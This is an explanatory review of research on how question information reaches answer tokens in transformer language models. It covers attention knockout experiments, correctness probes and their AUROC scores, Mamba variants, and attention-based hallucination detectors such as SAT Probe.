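# Question-to-answer information flow in language models: do factual answers, and the signals of their correctness, depend on attention from the question?

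## How a question reaches an answer inside a language model

Question-to-answer information flow is the movement of information inside a language model from the words of a question to the positions where the model writes its answer. Language models answer many factual questions using information stored in their weights during training, which is called closed-book answering. They also produce fluent wrong answers, known as hallucinations. A model's internal activity tends to differ between right and wrong answers, and a simple classifier can often detect the difference. Researchers therefore ask how much the answer and this internal difference each depend on information from the question. They can test both because in the transformer, the architecture behind most current models, this information travels only through a mechanism called attention, and experimenters can switch off individual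 attention links.

In an example from *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model is asked "What is the capital of South Carolina?" and its answer begins "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education". Luo and colleagues call "South Carolina" (the subject) and "capital" (the property asked about) the exact question tokens, and "Columbia" the exact answer token. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) defines exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, change whether the answer is correct. Replacing "Columbia" with "Charleston" makes the answer wrong, but deleting "a hub for government" does not. Both teams used a language model to mark the tokens. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o, checked its work by hand, and found it correct in at least 95.8% of cases for each kind of token.

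### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A token is a word or a piece of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The two models studied in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens each, and an unusual name such as "Pietro Mennea" becomes four tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) notes that the embedding carries no context information on its own. At this stage, "capital" has the same vector in a sentence about South Carolina as in one about banking.

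Context comes from the layers, of which Geva and colleagues' models have 48 (GPT-2) and 28 (GPT-J). Each layer updates the vector at every position, and the updated vector is that position's hidden state. Writing $x_i^{\ell}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, the update is a sum:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a$ is what the layer's attention part contributes, and $m$ is what its MLP, a small feed-forward network, contributes. Each layer adds these to a running total instead of overwriting it.

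After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks the next token. It then adds that token to the input and repeats the process. So the hidden state that produces "Columbia" is the one at "is", one position earlier. The model computes the hidden state at "Columbia" only after it has chosen the word and added it to the input.

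### Attention and the causal mask

The MLP works on one position at a time. If layers contained only an MLP, the hidden state at "Columbia" could contain only the information about South Carolina that comes from the word "Columbia" itself.

Attention mixes positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. For position $i$, the head compares the query with the keys of the available positions $j$ and turns the scores into weights:

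$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head then adds up the values $v_j$ in proportion to the weights, and the result (after one more matrix multiplication) goes into the hidden state at $i$. If a head at "Columbia" puts weight 0.4 on "Carolina", then the value vector from "Carolina" makes up 0.4 of the mixture.

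The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model enforces this by adding minus infinity to the score of every later position, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The question's tokens therefore receive nothing from the answer. Within the question, "capital" receives nothing from "South Carolina", which comes after it. "Columbia" can draw on the whole question and on "It is", but not on the later mentions of the State House or the university.

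Since the MLP is local, information can move between positions only through attention. Geva and colleagues' method relies on this fact. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, have since proved a precise version and checked the proof by machine. An earlier position $s$ can affect what a head delivers to a later position $t$ through its value and its key, and both effects are multiplied by the attention weight $A_{ts}$. If the weight is zero, a small change at $s$ has no effect at $t$ through that head. *Sightline* extends this argument across layers to show that a small change at one position can affect another only if a route of attention links joins the two. Hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information along the sequence. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 models in Luo and colleagues' experiments are not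 hybrids.

Information can take an indirect route from the question to the answer. A head in layer 3 can draw only on the states of earlier tokens at that same depth, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, so information moves to later tokens and higher layers at once. Information about South Carolina may go from "Carolina" to the question mark in one layer, then to "is" a few layers up, and then to "Columbia". The method in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) is based on this movement and adds up contributions over all the paths between two positions. Blocking the direct link from "Carolina" to "Columbia" in one layer therefore leaves many indirect routes open.

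### Probes and their scores

A correctness probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and outputs a probability that the model's answer is right (or wrong; papers differ on which they code as 1). It is usually logistic regression, so it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

with $h$ the hidden state at one chosen token and layer, $w$ and $b$ learned from examples, and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Rounding $p$ to yes or no gives the probe's verdict. The language model itself stays as it was; only the probe learns.

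The training labels come from the model's own answers. Orgad and colleagues ask the model each question, let it answer freely, and label the answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference. They drop refusals, which are trivial to classify. The comparison is mostly automatic and can be crude. For example, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), who introduced the PopQA questions in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, counted an answer as correct if any part of it exactly matched an accepted answer. Llama-3-70B may correctly answer a question that Llama-3-8B gets wrong, so each model needs its own labels and its own probe. Luo and colleagues sampled 2,000 training and 2,000 test examples for each benchmark.

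I would be careful about what a successful probe establishes.

The hidden states of right and wrong answers differ in a way that a weighted sum can detect. This difference might reflect something as simple as how obscure the subject is, and the model may not use it when writing an answer.

Researchers grade a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose three wrong answers get suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two right answers get 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC needs no cut-off between "suspect" and "fine", and a probe can't score well just by calling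 every answer wrong when most of them are. Luo and colleagues report AUROC multiplied by 100.

### The text of the answer and the signal of its correctness

With the probe in hand, it is possible to separate two questions that are easily run together.

The first question is whether the model still writes "Columbia" if later positions cannot attend to "South Carolina" and "capital". To study a question of this type, Geva and colleagues give a model a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", block chosen attention links, and measure how far the probability of the original next token ("Apple") falls. In the South Carolina example, the relevant position would be "is", where the model predicts the city.

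The second is about the correctness signal. The model first answers with its attention intact. The experimenter then feeds the question and the finished answer back in as one fixed input, a procedure called teacher forcing, and blocks the attention during this second pass. The answer text stays "Columbia", but the block can change the hidden state at "Columbia" or another answer token, and with it the probe's output. Luo and colleagues use this design.

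An answer and the signal of its correctness can depend on the question to different degrees. Without the words "South Carolina", a model cannot determine which state's capital to name, so the answer text should depend heavily on the question. Yet even without the question, a probe applied to the hidden state of an already written "Columbia" might still classify the answer as correct, because the word and the phrases around it carry enough of the information the probe uses. The reverse is possible too. Mallen and colleagues observed that for some kinds of question models often give the most common answer, such as "red" when asked for a colour. Such an answer hardly depends on the subject of the question, but its correctness does, so a probe would need information about the subject to classify it correctly.

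Fixing the text also preserves some information about the question. The model chose "Columbia" while it had full access to "South Carolina", and that word stays in the input when attention is cut. So if the probe's output stays the same after the cut, it did not depend on attention from the question during the second pass, but the question may still have influenced it through the choice of words.

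### Weights, gradients and interventions

The simplest way to measure dependence is to add up the attention weight that heads at "Columbia" place on "South Carolina". This takes one pass through the model, but it is a poor guide to whether the model uses those words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that the weight ignores the size of the value vector it multiplies, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes very little. Xu and colleagues, whose tool estimates which parts of a prompt a model's output depends on, describe a prompt in which the model attends to a delimiter that has no effect on its output. They also prove that a passage that receives little attention can determine the output.

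Gradient-based saliency asks how sensitive a result is to each link. Luo and colleagues compute, for the link from position $j$ to position $i$ in layer $\ell$,

$$S^{\ell}(i,j) = \left| A^{\ell}(i,j)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A^{\ell}(i,j)} \right|$$

and average it over the heads. $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss, the penalty for assigning low probability to the true label. The derivative gives the change in loss per unit of attention weight; multiplied by the weight, it estimates what removing the link would do, on the assumption that the effect is a straight line all the way down to zero. It often isn't. Ferrando and colleagues list saturation among the known troubles of gradients, and Xu and colleagues show where it bites: the gradient of an output token's log-probability contains the factor $1-p$, which all but vanishes when the model is nearly certain. For one in five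 outputs of Qwen3-8B in their data, the model leaves less than 1% of the probability to other tokens.

The same arithmetic applies to a probe. In logistic regression, the loss changes with the probe's raw score at a rate of $p - z$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $z$ is the true label. If the label is 1, this rate is fifty times smaller in magnitude when the probe gives 0.99 than when it gives 0.5. The saliency scores of all links shrink accordingly, whether or not the probe's output depends on the question. A near-zero saliency score can therefore mean either that the question does not matter for that answer or that the probe is confident and right.

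Intervention means changing something and watching the result, such as removing a word from the prompt or blocking attention links. Blocking attention links, known as attention knockout, is the most relevant form for question-to-answer flow. Intervention tests dependence directly, without assuming linearity, but it can miss dependence on content that appears twice, because removing one copy may change nothing when the other still supplies it. On prompts with duplicated content, Xu and colleagues found that removing one passage at a time separated used from unused passages with an AUROC of only 54.0 to 68.8 on the 100-point scale, not far above the 50 expected from guessing.

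The South Carolina answer contains such a duplicate, because it names the state twice after "Columbia". A probe at the answer's last token can get "South Carolina" from the answer itself even when every link from the question is gone, but a probe at "Columbia" cannot, because the causal mask hides all later tokens. Where the probe is placed can therefore affect how much the answer appears to depend on the question.

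### Four sets of questions

Luo and colleagues run their tests on four public benchmarks. Two, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, were built for reading comprehension and come with evidence passages, but the input in these tests is only the question and the model's answer.

PopQA, from Mallen and colleagues, has about 14,000 questions made by inserting names into 16 templates, one per type of fact. The running example fits the template "What is the capital of [subject]?" Another PopQA question is "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?" (Sarajevo). Mallen and colleagues deliberately included obscure subjects, and measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views.

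TriviaQA (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One of the simpler questions is "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?" (Egypt). Quiz writers often combine several clues, and the questions average 14 words and 1.77 named entities, which makes it less obvious which words count as the subject.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of about 113,000 questions written by crowd workers, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia articles. One asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, but finding it requires first working out that the musician is Andrew Wood. When a question doesn't name its subject, as here, blocking attention from the exact question tokens cuts off the clues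 that identify the subject.

Natural Questions contains real, anonymised Google queries, like "who got the first nobel prize in physics". Each comes with a paragraph-length answer and a short answer, where these exist. Mallen and colleagues found that well-known subjects dominate the set and that its varied phrasing often makes the type of fact hard to identify. They therefore built PopQA with fixed templates and subjects that vary widely in popularity.

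## Blocking attention from the question changes the answer

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout, the blocking of chosen attention links, on the model of experiments in which geneticists disable a gene and look at what goes wrong. They took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements that stop just before the answer. Each prompt, such as "Beats Music is owned by", names a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the model has to supply the attribute ("Apple"). The team kept only prompts that the model completes correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J, so the results describe how a model reaches a right answer. (Other teams have since run knockout on wrong answers.)

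### The procedure

1. Run the model normally and record the probability $p$ of the token it predicts, here "Apple".
2. Choose a receiving position and the positions to cut it off from. The receiver is the last token of the prompt, "by". The blocked positions are either all the subject tokens, all the other tokens, or the last position itself.
3. Choose a window of neighbouring layers. Geva and colleagues used 9 of GPT-2's 48 layers and 5 of GPT-J's 28. In every attention head of those layers, add minus infinity to the scores of the chosen links, just as the causal mask does for later positions.
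4. Run the model again, record the new probability $\tilde{p}$ of the same token, and compute the relative change $(\tilde{p} - p)/p$.
5. Move the window up through the model and repeat.

If the probability of "Apple" falls from 0.50 to 0.20, the relative change is −60%. "Apple" may still be the most likely next word at 0.20, so a 60% fall does not mean that the model switches to another answer in 60% of cases.

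### One row of attention, blocked in two ways

Adding minus infinity changes the attention scores before the softmax turns them into weights. Some later papers instead set the weights to zero after the softmax. The two operations give different results, although papers describe them in nearly the same words.

In this example, each word of the prompt is one token, and one head at "by" has five scores whose exponentials are 1, 4, 1, 2 and 2. They sum to 10, so the softmax gives weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. To keep the arithmetic short, the value vectors are single numbers, 1, 5, 0, 2 and 1. The table shows what happens when an experimenter blocks "Beats" and "Music".

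| | Beats | Music | is | owned | by | Sum of weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Masked before the softmax | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Zeroed after the softmax | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.6 |

Masking removes "Beats" and "Music" from the total as well, so the remaining weights double. In general, if the blocked links held a share $b$ of the weight, masking multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-b)$. That factor is 2 when $b$ is 0.5 and 10 when $b$ is 0.9. Zeroing leaves the other weights unchanged, so the head's weights no longer sum to one and it contributes less.

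Masking removes the influence of "Music" more completely than zeroing, which still lets "Music" affect the output through the denominator. If the exponential for "Music" were 1 instead of 4, the total would be 7, the weights left after zeroing would be 1/7, 2/7 and 2/7, and the output would be about 0.86 instead of 0.6. With masking, the output is 1.2 in both cases. But masking also rescales the remaining weights, so the head draws twice as heavily on "owned" as it would in normal use, and that alone can disturb the prediction.

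Setting a score, rather than a weight, to zero would not block attention, because the exponential of zero is 1. In this example, "Beats" has a score of zero and still gets a tenth of the attention.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-J lose

Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct token by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the non-subject tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

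Of the subject tokens, only the last matters much. When the team blocked every subject position except one in GPT-2, the prediction usually stayed the same if the open position was the last token. If the open position was an earlier token, the probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. Because of the causal mask, only the last token can represent the whole name.

The 60% figure needs correcting because many prompts begin with the subject, so blocking the subject often blocks the first token too. In both models, cutting the last position off from the first token hurts the prediction, whatever that token is. With the first position left open, the largest fall shrank from 60% to 40%. The effect of blocking the relation shrank proportionally more in part of GPT-J, from a steady fall of about 20% between layers 5 and 20 to less than 5%. I think 40% is the better estimate of how much the direct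 link to the subject contributes. The rescaling may explain some of the difference, since a head that normally puts most of its weight on the first token will put far too much on everything else when a mask removes that token.

The size of the fall also depends on the width of the window. Geva and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 21 layers. The order of the two effects stayed the same, but wider windows gave larger falls, and blocking the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 had no noticeable effect. They suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers. A narrow block may also miss information that crosses in lower or higher layers. They list this "information leakage" as a limitation of the method and as their reason for using windows.

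### Enrichment, transfer and extraction

Knockout shows where the last position depends on the subject, but not what information it receives from the subject. To find out, Geva and colleagues converted intermediate vectors into rankings of vocabulary words, using the operation that the model applies after its last layer. This conversion is only approximate, especially in early layers. Based on the rankings and further interventions, they proposed that factual recall happens in three stages.

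In the early layers, the model adds facts about the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token, a step called enrichment. Among the 50 top-ranked words at that position, excluding common words, the share that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Joe Montana", the top words in GPT-J's layer 22 include "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Most of the enrichment comes from the MLPs. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while removing attention's output cut it by less than 30%. If the relation comes after the subject, it can't affect this step, so the model collects facts about Beats Music before it reaches the words "owned by".

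**Transfer.** Information about the relation moves to the last position. This is the earlier of the two effects in the knockout experiment.

Attention heads in the upper layers attend from the last position to the enriched subject and extract the attribute that fits the relation. An extraction occurs when the top-ranked word in attention's output at the last position matches the model's final prediction. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the rate to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the non-subject tokens reduced it to 31.5%. When an extraction occurred, the attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so the heads do more than copy the top word from that state.

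Extraction also appears to depend on enrichment, since the extraction rate fell by up to half when the team gave the attention layers an early, unenriched version of the subject's state. The evidence for the order of the stages is therefore fairly good in these two models. The evidence that attention and the MLPs have separate roles is weaker, because the MLPs at the last position also produced the final answer in 31.3% of GPT-2's prompts, sometimes without any extraction by attention.

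### Why some of the probability survives

Even the largest average fall leaves "Apple" with 40% of its original probability. Leakage through other layers can explain part of what remains. Another explanation, from *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023), is that some of the support for the right answer never depended on the subject.

They studied 106 prompts covering 10 relations, mainly in a model called Pythia-2.8b. The step from the running sum in the hidden state to the scores of output words (the logits) is close to linear, which makes it possible to calculate how much each head or MLP adds to the score of "basketball", and to divide a head's contribution between the words it attends to. The team found four kinds of contributor:

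- Subject heads attend to the subject and output facts about it, relevant or not. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball".
- Relation heads attend to the relation and promote many answers of the right type, such as a whole range of sports, with little regard to who the player is.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the last position also promote answers of the right type across the board.

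Subject heads supply 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, excluding several components that lower the score. So more than half comes from relation heads and MLPs, which do little to distinguish one country from another. If an experimenter blocks attention to the subject, the model's output should still favor countries, and "France" will keep some of its probability. That remaining probability therefore doesn't prove that information about the subject arrived by another path.

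Sometimes, though, information about the subject does reach the relation words. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation words. They suspected that earlier heads had copied facts about the player into the hidden state at "sport". To test this, they blocked all attention from the relation words to the subject, and the head then promoted the same set of sports for every player.

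The smaller model also shows signs of this relay. For Michael Jordan, one mixed head in Pythia-2.8b adds 0.40 to the score of "basketball" from the subject tokens and 1.03 from the relation words. For the baseball player Mike Trout, the same head adds 0.52 and 0.60 to the score of "baseball". The relation words are the same in both prompts, so they must carry information about the player.

Blocking only the direct link from the subject to the last position leaves this relay open, so a small fall in the answer's probability may mean that the information passed through "plays the sport of" instead. Only tokens after the subject can relay its information. In the South Carolina question, "capital" comes before the state's name and so cannot. How much information the relay carries probably varies between models. In GPT-2, blocking only the link from the subject's last token removes most of the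 answer's probability, so the relay matters less there.

### Other languages

GPT-2, GPT-J and the Pythia models work mainly in English. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) repeated the knockout on three multilingual models (XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5) with prompts in English and up to ten other languages. They used windows covering 18% of the layers, about the same proportion as in the original experiment, and again kept only correct predictions.

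The result for the subject carried over to all three models. Blocking it did the most damage in the later layers, fairly consistently across languages. The result for the relation carried over only partly. In XGLM, blocking the non-subject tokens hurt most in the early layers but continued to matter until the end. In EuroLLM and mT5, the effect peaked twice, early and late. So the relation does not always arrive before the subject, and Fierro and colleagues conclude that knockout alone cannot establish the path it takes. A late peak could mean that the last position gets the relation directly, or that the other tokens pass on information they got from the subject.

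They also found that MLPs at the last position do more of the final extraction in XGLM and EuroLLM than in English-only models. When an MLP does this extraction, attention may carry only the information the MLP needs to look up the answer. Blocking that attention would still lower the answer's probability, so knockout cannot distinguish attention that carries "Paris" from attention that carries only "France".

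In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) read the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B layer by layer without blocking any attention. When the model correctly answered a question in another language, the English answer usually appeared first at the last position, around layer 21, and the model translated it into the language of the question in the final layers. The relation also reached the last position less reliably for non-English prompts. At layer 16, the English word for the relation ranked first there for 32.65% of non-English prompts, compared with 43.30% of English ones. Such readings cannot show that the model uses the word, but they suggest a problem for attention knockout. Once the English answer has formed, the last position may no longer depend on the question, so blocking attention only above that layer could miss a dependence in lower layers.

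### Models without attention

Mamba models have no attention layers. Instead, they carry information from earlier tokens in a running state that each new token updates. Two teams have adapted knockout to these models, and their methods differ in a way that matters for direct links.

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, found it difficult to cut the connection between two particular tokens in Mamba-2.8b, because each layer mixes neighbouring tokens before it updates the state. Instead, they blocked everything a token sends to later tokens by replacing its input to the mixing step with an average over ordinary text. They tested 700 facts, using windows of 10 layers. Blocking the non-subject tokens in the early-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject also lowered this probability in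 the early layers, where the model assembles the name from its pieces, and in layers 43 to 48, which pass the subject's information on to later tokens.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) cut individual connections between tokens. A Mamba layer can be written as a table of token-to-token weights, much like an attention matrix, and they set chosen entries to zero. They compared several Mamba models with GPT-2 on 672 facts that all the models complete correctly. Blocking the subject in the late-intermediate layers lowered the probability of the correct answer in every model. The relation mattered in the very early layers of GPT-2 but only in the later layers of the Mamba models. Llama 3 and Mistral, which belong to the model families that Luo and colleagues used, followed the same pattern as GPT-2.

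The two teams therefore disagree about whether Mamba uses the relation in early-middle or later layers. I think the most likely reason is that they blocked different connections. Endy and colleagues cut only the connection from the relation words to the last position, whereas Sen Sharma and colleagues also stopped the relation words from passing information to each other and to the tokens in between. If information first combines across the relation words and reaches the last position later, both results would follow, and blocking only the direct connection would reveal just the final step.

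Endy and colleagues found the first-token effect in GPT-2 but not in the Mamba models. They connect this with earlier research showing that heads concentrate attention on the first token mainly when the weights have to sum to one. Mamba's weights don't have to, so zeroing one does not rescale the others. This fits the idea that some of the original 60% fall came from the rescaling.

In Mamba-1 and a related model, Falcon-Mamba, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the right answer. In Mamba-1, the probability rose to nearly 1 regardless of where it started. This result has no explanation yet. Blocking a connection can evidently remove something that was lowering the answer's probability, so a change in probability does not directly measure how much useful information the connection carried.

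### Questions with several answers

All the prompts so far call for a single word, so the model has written none of its answer when the experimenter measures the probability. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked for lists. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers "List three cities from China:" with Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. They tested that model and Mistral-7B-Instruct on cities, songs and films, and analysed only lists in which all three answers were correct.

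Both models promote all three answers at every step and then, in the last few layers, suppress the ones they have already given. Attention carries the country's name to the last position, where the MLPs use it to promote that country's cities. In GPT-2's extraction stage, by contrast, attention itself usually delivers the answer, although attention did promote answers more clearly for cities than for songs or films.

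To see which words the MLPs rely on, Yan and Jia set the attention weights from the last position to a chosen word to zero in every head and layer. When they cut off "China", the MLPs promoted all three cities less. When they cut off "Beijing", the MLPs suppressed "Beijing" less, but they also promoted "Shanghai" less. An earlier answer therefore helps prevent its own repetition and helps produce the next answer, though it contributes less to the next answer than the subject does.

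They found the same dependence on both the subject and the earlier answers when they added noise to some of the words and then restored parts of the model's original activity. Restoring the most effective parts raised the probability of the next answer by about 0.55 or more, whether the noise was on the subject or the earlier answers.

Ordinary knockout can underestimate how much a model normally relies on an attention link, because later layers can compensate for its loss. When Yan and Jia blocked the last position from attending to itself, the MLPs in the final layers promoted the answers more strongly. Chughtai and colleagues cite similar self-repair in other work on factual recall, so they removed only a component's direct contribution to the output score, which kept later layers from compensating.

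When an answer is longer than a word, the text the model has already written also carries information from the question. Suppose a model answering a question about China has written "Beijing" and is about to write "Shanghai". It can infer China from the word "Beijing" alone, and the hidden state at "Beijing" also contains information from "China". Blocking attention between "China" and the current position removes neither source. Blocking attention between "China" and every later position, in every layer, removes the second source, but the word "Beijing" stays in the input. Such a broad block also moves the model further from its normal operation, and Geva and colleagues found that widening the window of blocked layers was enough to cause larger falls in probability.

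## Strong reliance on the question occurs in right and wrong answers

The knockout experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J used only prompts that the models complete correctly, so they don't show whether wrong answers depend less on attention to the subject. If they do, weak dependence would suggest an error. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) supports this idea, finding that Llama-2 tends to answer wrongly when it attends little to the key entities in a question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) later identified a group of wrong answers that depend on the subject about as strongly as right answers do. Detectors that work well on other wrong answers mostly fail on this group.

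### Attention to key entities predicts accuracy

Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat a factual question as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy. A question about the birth year of the basketball player Michael Jordan has one constraint, the player. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two, the author and the date. Each constraint $k$ consists of $C_k$, the tokens that express it, and $V_k$, a check that returns 1 if the answer satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is a factual error if any check returns 0. For example, *The Old Man and the Sea* is a factual error for the Hemingway request because it was published in 1952, even though it satisfies the author constraint.

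For each constraint, the team recorded how much the last position of the prompt attends to $C_k$, just before the model writes its answer. When a constraint has several tokens, they took the largest weight:

$$A^{\ell,h}_{T,C} = \max_{c \in C} A^{\ell,h}_{T,c}$$

Here $T$ is the last position, $\ell$ the layer and $h$ the head. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite a finding by Meng and colleagues (2022) that the last subject token matters most, which would suggest using that token alone. Llama-2 usually follows this pattern, but there are exceptions, such as "Kelly Oubre Jr.", where it attends mainly to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr."

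The team's detector, SAT Probe, is a logistic regression on these weights:

$$\hat{p}_k = \sigma\left(\sum_{\ell,h} w_{\ell,h}\, A^{\ell,h}_{T,C_k} + b\right)$$

The result $\hat{p}_k$ is the estimated probability that the answer satisfies constraint $k$. The smallest Llama-2 model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the probe has 1,024 inputs. It uses no hidden states and no attention to other words. For questions with two constraints, the team multiplied the estimates, so 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.45 for the whole answer.

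They tested the probe on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using over 40,000 prompts from ten datasets. The table gives the smallest model's results on the seven datasets that have one constraint per question. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Popularity is the number of site links on the entity's page in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had this number for four of the datasets.

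| Question about | Model's accuracy | SAT Probe (AUROC) | Confidence (AUROC) | Popularity (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 18% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Football team's founding year | 13% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Movie's director | 58% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Song's performer | 22% | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Person's citizenship | 63% | 0.71 | 0.51 | – |
| Organisation's headquarters | 61% | 0.75 | 0.77 | – |
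| Person's mother tongue | 48% | 0.98 | 0.89 | – |

Across all three model sizes, SAT Probe scored between 0.70 and 0.98 on these datasets, and confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.93. On the three datasets with two constraints, the probe's scores for the whole answer ranged from 0.63 to 0.84. The probe and confidence make different errors. For example, the model is sometimes confident but wrong when it attends very little to the constraint. A detector that combined both usually did best.

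Part of the probe's success comes from popularity. The attention weights alone predict how popular a basketball player is, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in each model, and the models answer more accurately about popular players. But SAT Probe scored higher than popularity in all twelve available comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.18. Attention therefore contains some information about correctness that this measure of popularity lacks.

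The score of 0.98 for mother tongues calls for some caution, because many of the errors on those questions may come from how the answers were graded rather than from missing knowledge. Larger models usually know more facts, yet accuracy on mother tongues hardly changes with model size (48%, 46% and 46%), while accuracy on players' birth years rises from 18% to 66%. The team counted an answer as correct only if its first tokens exactly matched the reference, and they acknowledge that this adds noise.

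These experiments measured attention without changing it, so they cannot show that weak attention causes errors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also saw the model fail on some questions despite attending to the constraint, and they left those failures for later research.

### Recognising an entity changes how much a model attends to it

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give one reason why attention varies between entities. They asked the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 about several attributes of players, movies, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the cases in between.

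They then used sparse autoencoders to compare the hidden states at the last token of each entity's name. These separately trained networks rewrite a hidden state as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, with most of the weights at zero. Each direction can be treated as a feature that is active on only some tokens. For each feature, they calculated the share of known entities that activate it minus the share of unknown entities that do.

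The best features, in the middle layers, are active almost only on known entities or almost only on unknown ones, and this holds for all four entity types. One feature in Gemma 2 2B responds to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while another responds to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

In later layers, the heads that extract attributes attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. To test whether the features influence this attention, the team changed the hidden state at the entity's last token. Adding the direction for unknown entities reduced attention to the entity, even when the model knew it, while adding the direction for known entities increased attention. The direction for unknown entities had subtler effects in the 9B model.

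The same directions affect whether the model answers at all. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuses some questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown direction made it refuse nearly all of 100 such questions. Adding the known direction made it invent an answer to a question it normally refuses, about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

So recognition causally affects attention, which helps explain why SAT Probe works. But recognising an entity is different from knowing a particular fact about it. The team asked about up to six attributes of each movie, and a movie with two right answers and four wrong ones would still count as known. The model should then attend strongly to the movie's title even when it gives the four wrong answers.

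Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that separate right answers from wrong ones before the model starts to answer. In the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, the best feature reached an AUROC of 0.73. That feature is active on ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain information.

### Separating wrong answers by their dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues propose that models make some factual errors by using real associations with the subject. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because Obama and Chicago often occur together in training text. By contrast, a model that has no information about Brenda Johnston may complete a sentence about her birthplace with "Portland", an answer that has little to do with her.

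All 12,293 prompts in their experiments are about people and follow one of four templates, which ask for the person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth (for example, "The name of the father of [subject] is"). The team ran the prompts on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 and compared the answers with Wikidata. When a simple match failed, another language model judged whether the answer was correct.

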